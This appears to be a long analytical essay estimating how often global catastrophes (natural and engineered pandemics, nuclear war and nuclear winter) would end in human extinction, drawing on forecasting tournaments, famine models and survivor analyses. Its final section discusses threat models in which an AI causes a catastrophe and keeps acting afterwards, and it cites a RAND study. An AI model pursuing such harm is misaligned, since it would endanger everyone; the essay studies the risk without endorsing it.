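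### What humanity's long survival shows

Humans have lived with natural disease for as long as they have existed, and it has never wiped them out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this observation into a limit on the risk from all natural causes together. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

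P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 each year, the species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, and it would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long if its yearly risk had been 1 in 870,000.

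Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic by 2100 at 1 percent. Dividing that by each upper limit on the chance of extinction gives a minimum ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk, as long as the ancient extinction rate still applies.

| Highest yearly rate of natural extinction | Highest chance of natural extinction by 2100 | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.56% | 1.8 |
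| 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% | 11 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% | 110 |

The true minimum for pandemics should be higher, because the limits also cover asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger. The superforecasters' forecast of 0.0018 percent for extinction from natural pathogens is within all three limits. The biosecurity experts' forecast of 0.01 percent is slightly above the strictest.

One doubt about reading the past this way is that only a species that has survived can study its own record, so a long record might reflect luck instead of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to become able to study its past. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that ever reached that point would mostly have done so early, and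 would find a short record.

The bias is severe only if reaching that stage always takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that development could have gone faster.

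The other doubt is harder to answer, because the risk may have changed. For most of those 200,000 years people lived in small, scattered bands, and a disease that killed a whole band would often have died out with it. The record is good evidence that natural diseases rarely threatened the species under those conditions, but it includes few global pandemics, if any, so it is weak evidence of how often one would kill everyone.

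Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could turn a local danger into a global one. They calculate that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit on the past risk. Better medicine and public health lower the risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging, though it admits that good data are scarce.

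Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. Most of the clear cases are amphibians. Thorstad counts a single confirmed mammal, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Ships had brought black rats carrying a disease that they survived but the native rats did not, so the disease still had hosts as the native rats died out. The native rats also lacked the protection that humans get from living almost everywhere. Disease seldom leaves a trace in fossils, so older cases may have gone unrecognized.

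### Pandemics that people cause

The survival record provides no evidence about dangers that did not exist until recently, and it cannot rule out that someone could make a pathogen worse than any natural one. 80,000 Hours points out that natural selection does not push viruses to be as destructive as possible, but a person who wanted to do harm could aim for that. Deliberate design could therefore weaken the premise about lethality.

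Repeated attacks could weaken the protection that isolation and immunity provide. A natural outbreak might miss an island or die out there, but attackers could try again. Anyone able to make one dangerous pathogen might also make others, and immunity to the first would not necessarily protect people from the next. Some scientists also fear that mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, could evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants.

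All this shows only that the premises could fail. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would depend on the society that the first attack was destroying, and could not test in advance whether a pathogen would work as intended on a global scale. The Soviet biological weapons program, the largest known, employed about 9,000 scientists, but Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that, in 20 years, it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. That judgment is uncertain because the program was secret, and the program was not meant to cause human extinction.

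The motive to cause extinction matters as much as the ability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, but they thought deterrence could give an insecure state a reason to build one. They also say that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and Ord says much the same. Thorstad thinks research on the cult makes clear that it did not want to destroy all of humanity. If he is right, the best-known example of a capable group with that aim is mistaken.

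Defenses may also do less against the worst attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because an attacker seeking extinction would design the attack to overcome medical defenses. If the 20 percent also applied to catastrophes, better health care would save many lives and lower the ratio by about a fifth, because most of the catastrophes it prevented would not have caused extinction.

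### Three models of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons and research in three ways. They describe the results as initial guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude. In each estimate they had to link a pandemic to human extinction, and they did not base that link on evidence about survivors.

The estimate in the simplest model comes from the 2008 Oxford conference survey, where the median respondent gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Respondents had to judge for themselves how likely mass death was to lead to extinction.

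Another estimate starts from a report on risky influenza and coronavirus research that the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote for the US government. Gryphon put the chance that an American laboratory accident would start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse. They call this figure "somewhat arbitrary" but think it is very cautious.

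The last model extends power laws to enormous death tolls. For terrorism it uses a tail exponent of 0.5 and one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They assume that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction as society broke down, which gives a 0.0000014 chance of extinction a year. For war, they use an exponent of 0.41 and assume one new war every two years. They also assume that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the wars that killed more than 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

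| Model | Assumed step to extinction | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | Respondents' own judgment | 2% (by 2100) |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 10 attacks that kill over 5 billion | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 1 in 10 biological wars that kill over 5 billion | 0.005% |

The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01 percent chance of causing human extinction, which is within the range of the calculated results. The biosecurity experts gave 1 percent, which is about 70 times the highest calculated result and much closer to the conference survey's estimate.

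Under the power-law model with these exponents, an event that kills more than 830 million people, a tenth of today's population, is two to three times as likely as one that kills more than 5 billion. If one in ten of the larger events leads to extinction, as assumed, a war that kills more than a tenth of the population is about 21 times as likely as one that causes extinction. For terrorism, the ratio is about 25. Most of each ratio comes from the one-in-ten assumption. If only one attack in 1,000 that killed 5 billion people led to extinction, the ratio for terrorism would be about 2,500.

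The laboratory model does not give a ratio of catastrophes to extinctions, because most of its pandemics would kill less than a tenth of humanity. The largest death toll in the Gryphon report was 80 million, about 1 percent of humanity. The model estimates one extinction per 10,000 pandemics. If 1 in 100 of those pandemics killed at least a tenth of humanity, there would be 100 catastrophes for every extinction, and if 1 in 10 did, there would be 1,000.

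### Thorstad's criticisms and the replies

Thorstad argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support for their estimates, and that many of those estimates are in any case orders of magnitude below the 1 to 3.3 percent that prominent effective altruists give for an existential biological catastrophe. Their reliance on assumed steps supports his first criticism. Their terrorism model also needs a rate of deadly attacks, but they count about one bioterrorism incident a year, and only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the model's estimate about 40-fold. It would not change the ratio of extinctions to catastrophes, because both would become rarer by the same factor.

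Millett and Snyder-Beattie would answer that their calculated models are low by design. The models rely on past data, so they leave out technology that puts powerful biological weapons within reach of many more people, which the two researchers consider the main source of future danger. That omission could justify a higher estimate, but it doesn't show how much higher. Thorstad similarly objects that Ord documents laboratory accidents, state weapons programs and the spread of biotechnology, then gives a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics without an argument connecting that evidence to the estimate.

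Thorstad also rejects Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He doubts that anyone would expect 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic to include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, a commenter, replied that this is the wrong set of repeats. He would ask how many of 10,000 natural pandemics would kill more than half or nine-tenths of the people they infected, and what would happen then, though he does not claim to know the answer. Byrnes is right that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison. It has about 7 million recorded deaths, and many estimates of the true toll are far higher, but even 20 million deaths would be only about a quarter of 1 percent of humanity, so it is weak evidence about pandemics that kill a tenth.

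Thorstad also thinks people forget that a probability can be as small as one in 10 billion, or far smaller. If that were the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100, and the chance of catastrophe were the superforecasters' 1 percent, catastrophe would be 100 million times as likely as extinction. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* analyzes past epidemics and finds that larger yearly death tolls do not become rare fast enough to make extinction astronomically unlikely. That result depends on extending the trend far beyond the data, so it mostly shows that the record of past epidemics alone cannot justify such a tiny figure.

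Thorstad says that most experts share his skepticism. He cites researchers who expect any bioterrorist attack to use a poor strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. Critics reply that the views of a few groups of researchers are thin evidence about experts in general. Such skepticism is also limited evidence about the ratio. If most attackers are incompetent, catastrophes become less likely, but the rare attack that still kills 830 million people would probably be the work of someone exceptionally capable. Evidence that attacks usually fail could therefore lower the probability of extinction while leaving the ratio unchanged, or even reducing it.

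A separate criticism concerns the value of preventing extinction, which affects how much to spend on prevention but not how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, if extinction is prevented, humanity would keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to calculations that ignore the other dangers humanity would face over such a period. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction from other causes, for example, humanity's expected future would last about 1,000 years, and saving it would be worth 1/1,600 as much. Defenders of the longer estimate reply that assuming risk stays high forever is more contentious than assuming humanity will last as long as a typical mammal species.

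### Why experts and superforecasters differ so much

Biosecurity experts expected one engineered catastrophe in three to end in extinction, while superforecasters expected one in 80. The groups disagreed much less about how often smaller disasters would happen. Williams reports that the experts expected 3.4 biological attacks that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 2. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that deadly, and the superforecasters expected 0.68.

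The superforecasters and the experts may have given different figures because they had different culprits in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered catastrophe has a 60 percent chance of killing everyone if the people behind it intend that, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The superforecasters' figure would then imply that people who want everyone dead cause fewer than one in 200 engineered catastrophes, while the experts' figure would imply that they cause more than half. Even if such people always succeeded, they would have to cause about a third of all engineered catastrophes for the experts' figure to be right.

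That is a lot to attribute to a motive so rare that scholars still argue over whether Aum Shinrikyo had it. The experts may instead have thought that even an accident or an ordinary act of war could kill everyone, or that an AI might be the attacker. If they thought engineered pathogens had no natural limit, they would have little reason to expect survivors from any of these causes.

Recruitment may explain part of the gap, since the organizers sought out some experts interested in existential risk. In a reply to a reader, Williams and her coauthors said they would expect these experts to be more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference. The superforecasters became less worried during the tournament, cutting their probability of extinction from engineered pathogens tenfold. The cut also appears among those who completed both surveys, so dropouts alone don't explain it.

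Later assessments have not settled the question. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that he knew of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could plausibly be the main cause of extinction. For engineered pathogens, he cited both Millett and Snyder-Beattie's "extremely low" and Ord's 1 in 30, and said that robust estimates were not possible. 80,000 Hours, in a version of its guide that includes spending figures for 2026, still treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available, and thinks there may be few limits on how destructive an engineered pandemic could be.

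AI has added to the disagreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI could give people who want to kill millions an easy way to do it, and could help those who already have expertise do even more damage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* discusses his fear and notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence, because no AI-enabled attack on that scale has happened.

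## Nuclear war and the fate of its survivors

After a large nuclear war, many more people could starve in the nuclear winter than die in the explosions. Keeping strangers away would not protect survivors from the cold as it can from a disease, but a mild climate and a surplus of food would help.

The explosions alone could kill a tenth of humanity, but they would leave billions of people alive. In one widely used scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and kill about 360 million people directly. That is about half the number of deaths needed for a catastrophe. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, so a war that used more of them, or larger ones, could reach that number. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist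 Brian Toon expects fallout to kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions. Even if three times as many people died as in the scenario, about 7 billion would be left, and there might be no explosions in most of Africa, South America and Oceania.

### From burning cities to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometers away, and the blast can start more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that sends up a powerful column of hot air. The column carries up soot, which absorbs sunlight.

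The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most of it within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, is above the weather and mixes slowly with the air below. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that soot there can last for years and spread around the world. Sunlight heats the soot, and the air around it warms and rises, lifting the soot higher. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and lasted for months, but it contained at most 20,000 tons of soot, while the nuclear scenarios involve millions of tons.

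In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after six nuclear wars. They used a climate model to predict sunlight, temperature and rainfall, and fed the results into models of fisheries and four major crops: maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

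| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tons | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 million tons | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 million tons | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 million tons | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
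| 47 million tons | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 million tons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion. By this estimate, every war except the smallest would be a catastrophe.

The death tolls depend heavily on trade, politics and how people use the remaining food. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat everything in storage during the first year. Half of the grain normally fed to animals would then go to people. Each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and give the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, a war that produced 47 million tons of soot could cause 2.5 billion deaths from hunger. In a much more hopeful version, people waste no food, eat all the crops now grown for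 livestock and share everything equally across the world. The same war could then cause very few deaths from hunger, because there would be enough food for everyone.

With 150 million tons of soot, sharing food would not be enough. The air over farmland would cool by as much as 14.8°C, and crops would provide about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Cold would do the most damage in the north, as shown by the changes in each country's food supply in the second year.

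| Country | 5 million tons | 47 million tons | 150 million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +25% | −89% | −99% |
| United States | +71% | −79% | −99% |
| France | +59% | +11% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −72% | −94% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −16% | −84% |
| India | −1% | −18% | −65% |
| World | +14% | −37% | −77% |

The increases come from people eating grain meant for animals. Leaving aside the destruction in the war zone, a war between India and Pakistan could reduce Russia's food supply far more than India's. Many countries in Africa and the Middle East would suffer because they import much of their food and the exporters would stop selling.

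The team left out some ways of coping, such as planting hardier crops or growing seaweed. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light. Their count stops after two years, before crop losses peak, so more people could starve later.

Even if everyone killed in the explosions would otherwise have survived the famine, about 1 billion people would still be alive at the end of the second year, 200,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. The worst famine in the study halves the population fewer than three times, while extinction would take about 20 halvings.

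### The dispute over soot

These death tolls depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) models a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. In the model, 5 million tons of soot rise to the stratosphere, causing the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and destroying 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas.

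In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war, modeling the fires as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometers, where the weather soon removed it. Any clear effect on global temperature was small and ended within five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

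The Los Alamos team also ran their climate model with 5 million tons of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometers up, and this time the cooling was similar to what earlier studies had found. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the climate than about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, also traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

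Alan Robock of the Rutgers team and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, and covered too short a time. The simulations also left out the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported new simulations with more fuel and said their winds were slow enough for a firestorm. They argued that any soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would do so early. They accepted that the fire in their original simulation was not a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research.

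A simulation without condensation could keep smoke too low, because smoke needs the heat from condensing moisture to reach the stratosphere. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that dry smoke would need to be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air, at the top of the layer nearest the ground, to rise that high. In their simulations, dry firestorms fell short by a factor of two or more. But moisture also produces rain, which washes soot out of the air, and the National Academies committee lists this as a major unknown.

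A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got results between those of the other two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* found that the effect on the climate would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in some earlier work. ZME Science reports that the group expected 1 to 1.5°C of cooling if dense city centers burned, but little or none if only suburbs did.

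Some of the tournament's forecasters distrusted nuclear winter research because of the researchers' politics. One could equally distrust studies from laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but neither reason for distrust is evidence about how high smoke rises.

Estimates of the soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia also vary widely. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, cite a range of 20 to 290 million tons, although most climate studies have used 150 million. They tested 12 to 24 million tons in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year. With 12 million tons, the first northern summer was slightly warmer than normal. The average cooling in years 6 to 15 was about 0.2°C with 12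 million tons and 0.6°C with 24 million. This long-term cooling more than tripled because a larger amount of soot heats the air more and rises higher.

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review this research. Their committee did no modeling and gave no death toll. It thought a country would be more likely to use about half its weapons than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the Rutgers team's. If the amount of soot were proportional to the number of warheads, there would be about 70 million tons instead of 150, but there would be more if the first warheads hit the most flammable cities. The committee found especially large uncertainties about the fires and about how societies would respond.

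According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. It also called for systematic comparisons between models. By October 2026, Toon said, no federal agency had set up a research program. A United Nations scientific panel was still updating its own assessment in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

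### What the soot dispute means for the ratio

Evidence against nuclear winter would be good news, but it could lower the ratio of catastrophes to extinctions. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of a war between India and Pakistan by 2100 and a 1 percent chance of a much larger war between the United States and Russia. If only the larger war could kill everyone, and it would have a 5 percent chance of doing so, the probability of extinction is 0.05 percent.

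If the Rutgers team is right about the famine, both wars are catastrophes. Their combined probability is 4 percent, and the ratio is 80. If soot from the smaller war stays low in the atmosphere, only the larger war is a catastrophe, and the ratio falls to 20. It falls because there are fewer survivable catastrophes, while the chance of extinction stays the same.

If soot stayed low after the larger war too, the explosions might not kill a tenth of humanity, and extinction would be far less likely than 0.05 percent. The ratio would then depend on rarer events, such as a war with many more warheads or a complete breakdown of trade. The National Academies' point about countries using half their weapons implies that the very worst wars are less likely, but many of the smaller wars fought instead would still be catastrophes, so the ratio should rise.

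If one nuclear catastrophe in four is as bad as the 150-million-ton war, and the others can't cause extinction, then the superforecasters' one in 54 implies that about 7 percent of the worst wars would kill everyone. The nuclear experts' one in 15 implies that more than a quarter would. Even the worst famine modeled in the Rutgers figures leaves about 1 billion people alive after two years, so both forecasts imply that in some wars something else would later kill the survivors.

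### Islands that could feed themselves

Some of the survivors would probably be in Australia and New Zealand. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson applied an earlier version of the Rutgers team's crop-loss estimates to the food production of 38 island nations. Even with 150 million tons of soot in the atmosphere, five of them could produce at least 2,200 calories per person per day, enough for people to maintain their weight.

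| Island nation | Calories per person per day, normal | With 150 million tons of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |

These figures are preliminary. Boyd and Wilson later revised some of their numbers but kept their main conclusions. The five countries together have about 34 million people, almost 7,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold. Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another 4 million.

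Australia does well mainly because of wheat, which would supply almost half of its calories if trade stopped. In the Rutgers model, Australian wheat yields rise or fall only slightly, because the cooler weather suits the crop. This result covers only one crop in one model, and the team used spring wheat to represent all wheat.

Boyd and Wilson worry more about whether New Zealand could transport its food than about how much it could grow. The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel, and almost all its food travels by road. Without trade, machines would break down and nobody could get parts to repair them. Boyd and Wilson think the country could end up farming as people did in the eighteenth century. They disagree with Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions.

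This disagreement matters a lot for whether civilization would recover, but much less for whether humans would survive. Historians commonly estimate that about 100,000 Māori were living in New Zealand without engines or metal tools when Captain Cook arrived in 1769. Most New Zealanders today lack the skills of those Māori, but many know how to farm, and the country would have tens of millions of sheep and cattle.

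Australia is an American ally and hosts US-aligned intelligence stations, so it could be a target. It might also attract large numbers of refugees or be invaded. But a war would cause extinction only if it left no lasting population in Australia, New Zealand, the smaller islands or anywhere else with enough food.

### After a collapse

After any catastrophe, people who survived the first few years could still die out later. The most detailed attempt to estimate this danger is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She assumes that government, industrial farming, water supplies and power have failed almost everywhere for more than six months, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

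| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

The worst famine in the Rutgers study comes closest to her second case. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when a catastrophe leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive, even without a damaged climate. The lower end of that range is close to the tournament's threshold of 5,000.

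Rodriguez is pessimistic about most individuals' chances. She doubts that civilization would collapse in the mildest case, but if it did, she expects billions of people to live at first on what was left in shops, warehouses and homes. People would hoard and fight, and the supplies would keep a shrinking number of them alive for between a year and a decade. After that, she expects only tens of millions to survive, by hunting, gathering and simple farming, and about 99 percent of the 4 billion people who lived through the original disaster to be dead.

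The leftover supplies matter because they give people time to learn. Rodriguez describes fit, well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. But she estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for themselves. If just a tenth of those still alive after the first disaster could carry on farming, that would probably be more than 50 million people.

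Their skills would be less useful in a nuclear winter. A farmer who has always grown rice in a warm, wet climate may not know what to plant when summers turn cold. In the second and third cases, Rodriguez expects people to rely on stored food, fishing and modified farming for up to a decade, until the climate recovers. In the second case, she estimates that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would manage this.

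Her strongest reason for expecting survivors is that they would be spread out. Suppose 8 million people live in separate groups, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
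| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99 percent chance of dying out, so the last two rows are less alarming than they look.

The assumption of independence is doing most of the work, as she acknowledges. A drought or an outbreak of disease might destroy one group and miss the next, but a very long winter would affect them all. If s is the chance of something that kills every group, p is each group's chance of dying out otherwise, and n is the number of groups, then

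P(extinction) = s + (1 − s) × p^n

With thousands of groups, the second term is almost zero, so the chance of extinction is close to s. A 2 percent chance of a shared cause gives about a 2 percent chance of extinction, however many groups there are. That is close to the superforecasters' figure of one in 54 for nuclear war. A person could therefore agree with Rodriguez that scattered groups are hard to wipe out and still accept the superforecasters' figure.

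### How few people would be enough

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. This is the number needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she suggested that as few as 300 might be enough.

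A smaller population would not necessarily die out. Inbreeding would make inherited diseases more common, but people could still have healthy children. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million today. She cites evidence that they descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers have grown rapidly over the past 500 years.

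Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, is a smaller and more violent example. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and fewer than 20 Polynesians settled there. Ten years later only one of the men was alive, mostly because they had killed one another. By 1856 the island had almost 200 people.

Both groups had advantages that survivors of a nuclear war might lack. The Ashkenazi founders lived among millions of other people, and the Pitcairn settlers had fertile land and a warm climate. The examples show that a small gene pool need not be fatal, but they provide little evidence about whether a small group could find food after a nuclear war.

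Survivors would also need to be close enough to meet. Eight thousand people scattered in isolated families might die out, even though the same number in one valley could have children for generations. Rodriguez roughly calculated that, in her worst case, groups would either be large enough on their own or could find others by crossing an area about the size of England or Wales. She is less sure that they would want to, because people who feared disease or attack might avoid strangers until their own group was too small to last.

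### What could still go wrong

Rodriguez does not consider a second catastrophe, which a nuclear war could make more likely. If countries used only half their weapons, as the National Academies committee expects, thousands of warheads could remain for another war. Survivors might also face an epidemic without medicine or a volcanic eruption without food reserves. Any of these would be more dangerous to a population of 100,000 than to one of 8 billion.

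Conflict could do some of the same damage more slowly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited war could set off failures in food, water, power and financial systems far from the explosions, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. Countries with surplus food might then fight to keep it. But people have to live near each other to fight over food, so violence becomes harder to sustain as survivors become fewer and farther apart. Conflict is therefore a better reason to expect many more deaths than to expect extinction.

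The climate could also stay cold for much longer than Rodriguez assumes. The National Academies committee says changes to snow and ice might trigger long-lasting ice age conditions, because white surfaces reflect sunlight and keep the planet cool. Stored food would not last through centuries of cold. Humans survived the last ice age, when the world was about 5°C colder than now, but they had grown up with the skills they needed.

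Damage to the ozone layer would make survival harder. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new modeling in which such a war damages the layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. More ultraviolet light would then reach crops and people around the world. The Rutgers famine estimates don't include this effect, which could be serious in the southern countries where survival otherwise looks most likely.

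Toon, who reads the evidence most pessimistically, thinks deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could be ten times those from the explosions, and could approach the population of the planet. He points to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, which had similar but more extreme effects on the environment and led to the extinction of about 75 percent of known species. That impact shows that a long, dark winter can wipe out widespread species, but it is a less useful guide to what would happen to people, who can store food, burn fuel and fish from boats. Still, Toon is right that nobody has done enough research to be confident.

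No climate model has been tested against a real nuclear winter. Cheung and colleagues found that theirs became unstable with more than about 40 million tons of soot, so they couldn't use it for the largest war. Models could overestimate or underestimate the danger. The National Academies committee notes that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may make less difference, so 300 million tons might not be twice as bad as 150. But if someone thinks there is a one in five chance that the models badly underestimate the danger, and a one in ten chance that everyone would die if they do, that alone gives a 2 percent chance of extinction.

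### Decline after 2100

Many of these routes to extinction would take too long to count in the tournament. Suppose a war in 2060 leaves 100 million people alive, and each later generation is a fifth smaller than the last. In 2100 there would still be about 70 million people, and the population would not fall below 5,000 until about 1,100 years after the war.

A second disaster could also wipe out the survivors after 2100, too late to count in forecasts that end that year. If they had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wiped out each year, the chance of this happening by 2100 would be less than 1 percent, but over a 500-year recovery it would be almost 10 percent. Rodriguez's estimates don't cover this risk either, because she considers only the first generation of survivors and leaves out centuries of stagnation.

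Even a modest chance of delayed extinction would greatly change the ratio. If another 5 percent of nuclear catastrophes led to extinction after 2100, the superforecasters' one in 54 would become about one in 15, the same as the nuclear experts' forecast for 2100. The change could be even greater for natural pandemics. If another 1 percent of catastrophic natural pandemics led to extinction later, the superforecasters' one in 560 would become about one in 85.

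## Whether an AI would face the same physical limits

An AI that caused a catastrophe would have to use physical means, such as weapons, disease or damage to the climate. Remoteness, immunity and stored food would protect some people whether an AI or a government started the disaster. On this argument, an AI catastrophe should end in extinction about as often as any other catastrophe of the same kind. If AI catastrophes were a mixture of nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, the superforecasters' ratio for AI should lie between 54 and 80, but it was about 6.

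The argument assumes that an AI would have only the means we know about, that each of them leaves survivors, and that the AI would do nothing more once the first disaster was over. People who make the argument seldom mention the last assumption, perhaps because it holds for most other dangers. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, and a war usually ends when one side gives up or can no longer fight.

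### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested the argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They counted only the death of everyone as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

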